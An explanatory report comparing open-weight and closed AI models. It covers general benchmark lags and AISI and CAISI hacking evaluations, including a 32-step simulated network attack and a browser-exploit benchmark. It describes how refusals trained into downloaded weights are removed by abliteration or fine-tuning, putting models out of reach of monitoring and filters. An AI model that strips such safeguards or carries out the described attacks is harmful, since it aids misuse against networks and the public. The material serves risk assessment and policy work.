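# How far open-weight AI models trail closed models on weapons-relevant tasks

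## What does it mean to say that open-weight models are months behind?

An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers over weeks of computing until the model produces useful text and code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which is far too large for a home computer, but anyone who has the file can run the full model by renting a few servers of AI chips.

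Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, which means the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its partners, and users can only send requests and receive answers. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In AI, "open source" mostly means open weights too, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum from models used only inside a company to releases of weights, data and code together, and draws the critical line at the point where the public can download the weights.

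Closed models lead on the Intelligence Index, a single score that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis calculates from nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November 2026 with 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points in late October, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had 32 each. Alibaba's Qwen family is prominent more because it is widely used than because of top scores. Developers have built over 170,000 models on it, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

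Most estimates put open-weight models about four to seven months behind closed models in 2026. They are based much more on tests of general ability and hacking than on tests of anything close to a mass-casualty attack.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The provider of a closed model controls users' access to it and can therefore add safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can also run filters that catch what the refusals miss, monitor what users ask for, and ban accounts. If someone finds a way past a filter, the provider can fix the filter the same week. In the worst case, it can switch the model off.

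Almost all of this depends on controlling access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that no developer can apply monitoring, filters and bans to every copy of a model once its weights are public. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers may still monitor how they use it, but someone running a private copy has no host to monitor them.

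Refusals do come with the downloaded file, because they are trained into the weights, but they are easy to remove. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people who work on biosecurity policy, describes them as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that remains in the model. A technique called abliteration removes the refusals, and Hugging Face hosts free copies of models that have already been altered this way. A user can also train the model on new material, such as virology protocols, to make it better at the tasks its developer meant it to refuse.

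Developers cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models, according to People's Daily. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can publish a safer version, but the old one stays on other people's disks. AISI lists this permanence among the benefits of open weights, because a business that builds on such a model knows that no provider can alter or retire it. Users can also keep their data on their own machines, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

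Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, the decision depends heavily on the tests done beforehand. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release that model and keep monitoring it, whereas a developer of open-weight models has to make a final decision before release.

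### Lag and score gap

"Behind" can mean a gap in time or a gap in points, and one can be large while the other is small. We can illustrate this with an invented test, scored from 0 to 100, by tracking the best score so far among released open-weight models and among released closed models.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Best open-weight model | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

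Plotted against time, these scores form two rising lines. The lag is the horizontal distance between them. The closed line reaches 50 points in January and the open-weight line reaches 50 in July, so the lag is six months. The score gap is the vertical distance. In July the closed line is at 70 points and the open-weight line is at 50, so the gap is 20 points.

Suppose next that a closed developer has a breakthrough and reaches 95 in July instead of 70. The score gap jumps to 45 points, but the lag at the 50-point level is still six months, because the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached 50 haven't changed. Nobody can know in July whether the breakthrough has lengthened the lag, because that depends on when an open-weight model reaches 95.

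*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. By that rule, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, the lag being measured from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 could therefore be accurately described as a little over three months behind, or as nine points behind with the time needed to close that gap still unknown.

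The gap in scores also depends on the test. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version, which added several harder tests and gave most of the weight to questions or answers that developers cannot see. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Kimi fell to 46, so the gap grew from three points to twelve although neither model had changed. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the new version may give more weight to subjects where those models are weak. For example, Kimi led every model on one of the coding tests, with 67%, but scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks where the leader scored 63%.

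For weapons-relevant abilities, the lag should also be measured to the day the weights are released, which may be a week or two after the model's launch. When Artificial Analysis published the twelve-point figure, Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. Users could reach the model only through Moonshot's own services, so for purposes of misuse it was still a closed model. The best model that anyone could download trailed by 26 points. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in early November, and by the middle of the month Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 65, nineteen points above Kimi.

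Even a precisely measured lag can mean different things depending on when it is counted from. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates this with OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which crossed the same threshold 4.3 months later. Looking back from R1's release, open-weight models were 4.3 months behind. In September, the world had 4.3 months before the ability became freely available, but nobody could know that until R1 came out. Published lags measure how long past catch-ups took. People planning defences want to know how long the next one will take, and have to assume that it will resemble the last.

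### Why a few months matter for weapons

Suppose a closed model is the first to give real help with some dangerous task, and its developer protects it with good safeguards. Someone who wants that help for an attack can try to get past the safeguards, steal the weights, find a less careful provider, or do without. Once an open-weight model reaches the same ability, the attacker can use that model instead, and the closed model's safeguards no longer keep the ability from anyone.

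The lag therefore sets an upper limit on how long one developer's safeguards on its model can prevent misuse, because someone could steal the model or trick its filters sooner. The limit doesn't apply to defenses outside the model. Laboratories can still screen their customers and software companies can still repair their products, so AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

The argument relies on there being a lag in the dangerous ability itself, but the figure people quote usually measures something else. People use "the lag" to refer to three different quantities.

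The most familiar lag is in general ability, which evaluators estimate from a broad mix of tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. The research group Epoch AI put this lag at four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). The tests may include few weapons-relevant tasks.

The lag on weapons-related tests, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or finding the fault in a virology experiment, can be longer or shorter than the general lag, partly because developers can act on it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. On a coding test, the released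 model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can therefore limit a model's hacking ability while it nearly matches a closed model on other tasks. The effect here was modest, though, because the previous Kimi had solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks and the released model kept most of the improvement.

The lag in real help to an attacker matters most for safety and is the hardest of these to observe. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources available, such as search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Researchers measure it in trials that compare people working on a task with the model to people working without it. The result depends on the baseline used for comparison. Zhang makes this point about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already within reach, and notes that a shared baseline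 is often hard to establish. Every open-weight release also shifts the baseline for the next one, since a would-be attacker already has the earlier models.

Uplift also depends on who is using the model. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the intended user's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before they test. A model that explains a laboratory step clearly might help a trained biologist with a laboratory and funding a lot, but be useless to an amateur who has neither or to a state programme whose staff already know the step.

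The lag in how much models actually help an attacker could be longer or shorter than the lag in test scores. It could be longer if attacks fail for reasons the tests leave out, such as a lack of manual skill or trouble getting materials. It could be shorter if closed models refuse to help, because a weaker open-weight model that doesn't refuse may then be the first one useful to an attacker.

### Which attacks, and which evidence

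A mass-casualty attack here means one that kills or gravely injures hundreds of people or more. Releasing a dangerous pathogen or a nerve agent could do that. So could a cyberattack that disabled hospitals or a power grid for long enough, but most hacking doesn't, even when it causes huge financial losses, such as the theft of a billion dollars.

Evidence about open-weight models comes mostly from hacking and biology, partly because of company policy. Many AI developers have published frontier safety policies, which commit them to extra precautions if a model's abilities cross a stated threshold. As of April 2026, nearly all of these policies set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Zhang, so companies test those abilities. Among these weapons, biological ones get the most attention. A pathogen can spread by itself from a small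 release, whereas a nuclear weapon requires material that states guard closely and that a model's advice can't supply.

Hacking is also easier to test than biological weapons work. Evaluators can safely test whether a model can break into a simulated network, as often as they like. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen, so biological tests are limited to written questions or harmless laboratory work. The best measurements are therefore of hacking, which has the weakest link to mass death, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to any other ability.

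## How is the general lag calculated, and how large is it?

To calculate the general lag in months, an evaluator combines each model's test results into one score, then chooses a way to convert the scores into months. For the best open-weight models of spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months and the US government estimated eight. They roughly agree on how good the models were, so much of the disagreement comes from how they convert scores into months.

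### From test results to one ability score

A percentage on a test means little unless we know how hard the test is. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 78% and 44% on a test of rewriting programs in another programming language (CAISI, 2026). A plain average would give both tests equal weight, although only the second still distinguishes strong models. Evaluators also rarely give all models the same tests, because they replace tests that have become too easy with harder ones.

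Examiners have long had this problem with students who sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who solved what. CAISI treats AI models as the students and the individual tasks in its benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, which has one formula:

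p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model has a 50% chance. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

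Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them from a grid showing how each model did on each task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit the grid best. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Both can be estimated together because the grid holds far more results than there are unknown numbers. The formula can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of one hacking test and used the formula to estimate its score on the whole test, 32%.

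CAISI publishes the abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

### How the Epoch index joins its tests

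Epoch AI's general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rests on the same theory with two changes. It works with a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of single tasks, and it gives each benchmark a second number, a slope. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the slope, which determines how fast scores rise as models improve. Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

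| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply if their ability is near 145, but it barely distinguishes between models far above that level, which all score near 100%, or between models far below it, which all score near 0%. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range of ability.

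The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models that have taken more than one benchmark link them, so models that took different tests can be compared. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model scored 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. With a slope of 1, the formula puts the third model 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 3.6 units harder than the easy one, and the new model is 3.6 units more able than the old one.

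The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The calculation uses no release dates, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated ability has risen in a straight line over time. That steady rise makes it more reasonable to convert a distance in points into a number of months.

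Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, which can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In Epoch's October 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 scored 144, six points below GPT-5. In the May 2026 data, it scored 147, less than three points below GPT-5. Score gaps from different editions of the index are therefore only loosely comparable.

### Epoch's estimate of four months

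Epoch AI's most recent general estimate covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the last day on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than it. The number of days since then is the lag for that day, and the published lag is the average over the period.

Judging whether a model is "not significantly better" requires a statistical test, because an ECI is an estimate. A model may have scored well partly because it happened to be tested on benchmarks that suited it. Epoch measured this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all, and then refits the whole index on the new set. Repeating this many times gives each model a range of possible scores.

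Epoch uses paired comparisons, always comparing two models within the same refit. If a random draw makes a benchmark look unusually hard, it affects both models' scores, so part of the error cancels. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits.

By this rule, the average lag was four months. The average score gap was 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By the index's formula, if an open-weight model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, a model 8 ECI points higher should score about 84%. On WeirdML, it should score about 65%.

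The 5% rule is generous to open-weight models, because a model that loses to an old leader in 94% of the refits still counts as level with it. The less certain Epoch is about an open-weight model's score, the more easily that model counts as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months, which is the better estimate of the actual lag. Someone worried about misuse may still prefer the 5% rule, because it dates the catch-up to when it first became plausible.

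Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. It averaged over nearly three years, from January 2023 to October 2025, whereas the newer four-month estimate covers a shorter period. A later section discusses whether the lag is growing.

### One model, five possible lags

The measured lag depends heavily on the counting rule, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows. Moonshot released the model on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI's table gives it an ECI of 151.6, the highest of any open-weight model in the May study. One possible rule treats Kimi K2.6 as a GPT-5-level model, because GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0, and counts from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

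Kimi also beats a later frontier model, GPT-5 Pro, which narrowly passed GPT-5 in October 2025 with a score of 150.2. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November and scored 153.5. The lags below are calculated from the dates and scores in the table.

| Where the count starts | Date | Lag on April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5 (150.0) | August 7, 2025 | 8.4 months |
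| Release of GPT-5 Pro (150.2), the last frontier model that Kimi beats | October 7, 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Release of Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), the first model ahead of Kimi | November 18, 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Release of GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), if Kimi plausibly matches Gemini 3 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Release of GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), if Kimi plausibly matches GPT-5.2 Pro too | February 5, 2026 | 2.4 months |

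Epoch's stricter rule gives the five-month figure. No closed model was better than Kimi until November 18. The rule that yaroslavvb applied to the Artificial Analysis index also gives five months here.

The last two rows depend on the 5% rule. Kimi's score has an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and Gemini 3 Pro's has one from 150.8 to 161.4. Because the intervals overlap so much, Kimi probably scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of refits, in which case the count would start in December or later. The overlap doesn't prove this, because a paired comparison can separate models whose intervals overlap.

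An open-weight model's lag is shortest on its release day. Epoch's daily comparison adds a day to the lag for each day that passes without a better open-weight model. By the stricter rule, Kimi's lag grew from five months on April 20 to 6.3 months by May 28. Two evaluators can therefore report different averages because one measures only on release days and the other measures every day.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

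DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, four days after Kimi K2.6. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, with abilities similar to GPT-5's. But on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with recent American models on nine benchmarks in five subject areas. It committed to all nine in advance, so it couldn't pick the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine were not public. The results below are a selection.

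| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
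| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On the first three tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. On the last three, it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by more than 30. An evaluator who used only tests like the first three would have agreed with DeepSeek.

CAISI's estimate is sensitive to the choice and weighting of tests. CAISI gave each of the five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine tests in abstract reasoning. A single benchmark on which V4 Pro did poorly could therefore lower its overall score substantially. CAISI's formula also has no slope term, so it treats every task as separating strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas Epoch estimates a slope for each benchmark.

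Another objection, from a reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?*, is that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores differ from the official ones, which are about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI explains that it averages over tasks differently. The post's reply favored keeping CAISI's results out of its data because the models had run in a different setting. The mismatch is a good reason not to place CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek on a timeline of official scores. It is a weaker objection to the eight-month lag, since CAISI scored DeepSeek's model and its American rivals by the same rule.

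CAISI's chart also compares countries, with one trend line for the best American models and another for the best Chinese ones. The American line is roughly eight months ahead. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, but Alibaba, for example, keeps some of its larger Qwen models closed, so this is not exactly a comparison of open and closed models. The distinction doesn't matter for V4 Pro, which is open-weight and trails American models that are closed.

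### Public and private tests

CAISI's results suggest that open-weight models do worse on tests their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* checked this on a larger scale, with 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For most of them, it set a threshold at every five percentage points. Each lag is the time from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open-weight model did. This gave about 110 lags. The recent ones were roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

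The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers prepare for the public tests. Test questions can leak into a model's training data if the developer doesn't filter them out, and a developer can also keep adjusting a model to raise its scores on well-known tests. Either practice raises public scores more than ability. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own index and cites some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones.

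Some of the difference may come from how people run the private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' services and use the model through another company. These hosts sometimes introduce small faults that lower the model's scores, which makes the lag look longer. Such faults can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled. It also checked that the model was working properly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on the graduate-level science test.

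Closed models may have had unfair help as well. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, and closed developers may have seen ARC-AGI puzzles when testers sent them through the developers' services. If this raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too early and the private lag is an overestimate. Luck could also inflate the lag, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a slightly lucky run, and closed models have more chances at one since more of them are tested on most benchmarks.

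The subject of the tests might also affect the lag. Lags were longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the subject or the use of private benchmarks was responsible.

The threshold method also gives longer lags than Epoch's method, on both public and private tests. A strong new open-weight model may cross several thresholds at once, and closed models crossed the lower ones longer ago. In the discussion below the post, a reader asked what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro scored around 40% on the official ARC-AGI-2 test. The threshold method would record one lag of about five months, counted from closed models of November 2025, and another of eight or nine months at a lower threshold, while Epoch's method would keep only the most recent match.

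These data are rougher than CAISI's or Epoch's. Several of the public benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers. When a benchmark did not include an important model, Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about whether a threshold still counted, and people overruled some of them. Still, the lag on private tests was nearly twice the lag on public ones, and CAISI found the same pattern with a different method. Estimates based mostly on public tests, including Epoch's four months, are therefore probably too short.

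The post offers as speculation that the lag on real work is even longer, because large closed developers probably have more varied training data and more feedback from business customers, and so depend less on benchmarks to guide them.

### Estimates since May 2026

Epoch has not published a newer general estimate, but CAISI has assessed a newer model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point, and its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released on December 11, 2025. This implies a lag of about six months.

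Much of the apparent progress, from a lag of eight months to six, may come from a change in the tests. CAISI's July assessment covered four subject areas instead of five. It left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and added a second hacking test. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on each of the seven non-hacking tests that both took, but GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking puzzles, with 39% against an estimated 32%.

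yaroslavvb's figure for the same model, on the Artificial Analysis index, was only 3.4 months. Z.ai's own claim was bolder. It placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have prepared for, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6.

A model's scores also depend on how the evaluator runs it. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On tests where the leading models are only a few points apart, a difference that size could change which closed model an open-weight model appears to match.

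In *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, another writer redrew the chart with Epoch's ECI scores because the sudden collapse of the lag at the end of the Artificial Analysis version looked suspicious. The new chart plots, for each leading open-weight model, how many months earlier a closed model had reached the same ECI. It looked noticeably different, but GLM-5.2 had no ECI yet, so the chart couldn't confirm or refute the short lag for that model.

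Epoch AI's later studies cover narrower abilities. In September 2026, Epoch tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking. Probably no developer has trained its models for furniture assembly, so the furniture result fits the pattern of longer lags on tests that models weren't trained for.

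### Why one body reports four months and another eight

Epoch AI and CAISI reached similar estimates of open-weight capability in late April 2026. Epoch scored Kimi K2.6 slightly above GPT-5, the best closed model of August 2025, and CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5. They rated different models, and V4 Pro had no ECI score in Epoch's May data.

CAISI measured the lag as the age of the closed model that the open-weight model matched, which was eight months. Applying this method to Epoch's scores for Kimi K2.6 also gives eight months. Epoch instead counted from the last day on which the open-weight model would still have matched the leading closed model. Because the frontier hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025, this alone reduces Kimi's lag to five months, and the 5% rule can lower it further. Daily averaging raises the lag because it includes the weeks before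 a better open-weight model appears.

The choice of tests explains some of the remaining difference. Epoch can score only models with enough results on its benchmarks, most of which are public, while CAISI gave considerable weight to tests that developers couldn't see. If Epoch's index relied more on private tests, Kimi K2.6 would probably score lower and its lag would be longer, however the lag is counted.

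The better way of counting depends on what someone wants to know. Five months describes Kimi K2.6 well on the day it came out, because closed models had first passed its score five months earlier. For a defender who wanted to know how long GPT-5's abilities would stay behind a provider's safeguards after its release in August 2025, the answer was 8.4 months. When Epoch's study ended in late May, more than six months after Gemini 3 Pro came out, no open-weight model in the data had yet caught up with it by best-estimate scores.

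## How far behind are open-weight models on hacking tests?

On hacking tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly done about as well as closed models four to seven months older. The lag tends to be shorter on small, self-contained tasks than on attacks that take many steps.

A real attack on a company's network is a long series of small tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, stealing a password and moving from one machine to the next. Testers can measure a model on single tasks or on the whole attack.

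### Single tasks

AISI has a collection of tasks that each test one kind of skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography, exploiting a flaw in a program, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). For its July 2026 study, AISI used 70 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
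| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.) AISI then looked for closed models with a similar average success rate.

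GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months earlier. This held both on average and at each of the four difficulty levels. But AISI used only eight expert tasks, so it could easily have missed a small difference at that level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

These lags are shorter than the six to ten months that AISI had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. However, GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from just before a jump in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview (which Anthropic gave only to selected partners) made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever observed. AISI says it can't predict from its result whether open-weight models will make similar advances.

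CAISI used item response theory to combine several hacking benchmarks into one ability score, and found that GLM-5.2 scored similarly to Opus 4.6. That again implies a lag of about four months. The results on two benchmarks show how far ahead the newest closed models were.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
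| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw. The first points are for reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, and the last are for making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 averaged roughly 3.5 points per flaw, and Mythos Preview about 9.

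Mythos Preview was only ten weeks older than GLM-5.2, so a very large score gap existed alongside a lag of about four months.

CAISI ran the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for estimating a lag in ability, because a filter that stops a task also hides whether the model could have done it. But ordinary customers get versions with filters that block many hacking requests, so the scores overstate what they could do with those models. An attacker without special access would be comparing GLM-5.2 with the filtered versions. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test whether it would refuse. It did refuse most of a separate set of requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but an attacker doesn't have to state one.

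### A 32-step attack

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have planted weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps. The model starts by exploring the network and attacking websites, then steals passwords and moves between machines. Later it must reverse engineer programs and tamper with the company's system for building software, and the last step is to copy out the target data. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so going from step 20 to step 25 is harder than going from step 1 to step 6.

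AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model for hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, longer than AISI's headline figure of four to seven.

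AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them, though its other ranges gave broadly consistent results.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have ended around step 15 on average. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

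The difference was larger on ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from GLM-5.2's 24% in the same assessment, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20. Its score came entirely from the earlier stages of an exploit, which matters because an attacker who can only crash a browser hasn't taken control of anything.

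These results don't give a lag in months, because the institutes did not name the US models. The 76% average is well above the 57% that CAISI reported for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, so the comparison group probably included newer models. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run.

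No range in AISI's study has people or software defending it. "The Last Ones" also has no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers made sure that a path to the target exists. AISI and CAISI therefore concluded from Kimi K3's one success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and has already given it access to the network. The absence of defenders makes the range easier for every model, so it doesn't necessarily change the lag, but it might hide part of it. On a defended network, a model that makes more mistakes on the way to step 17 would set off more alarms, and defenders would have more chances to remove it.

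### Why long attacks show a longer lag

Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a model completes each of 32 steps with the same probability p, and a single failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is p³², and the average number of steps completed is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
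| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |

It would take hundreds of trials of a single step to tell these two models apart, but on the full attack, one finishes most of its runs and the other doesn't. Their average step counts are close to the 28.5 steps of the leading US models and the 17 of Kimi K3. However, real steps aren't equally hard, and a model can usually try again after a mistake.

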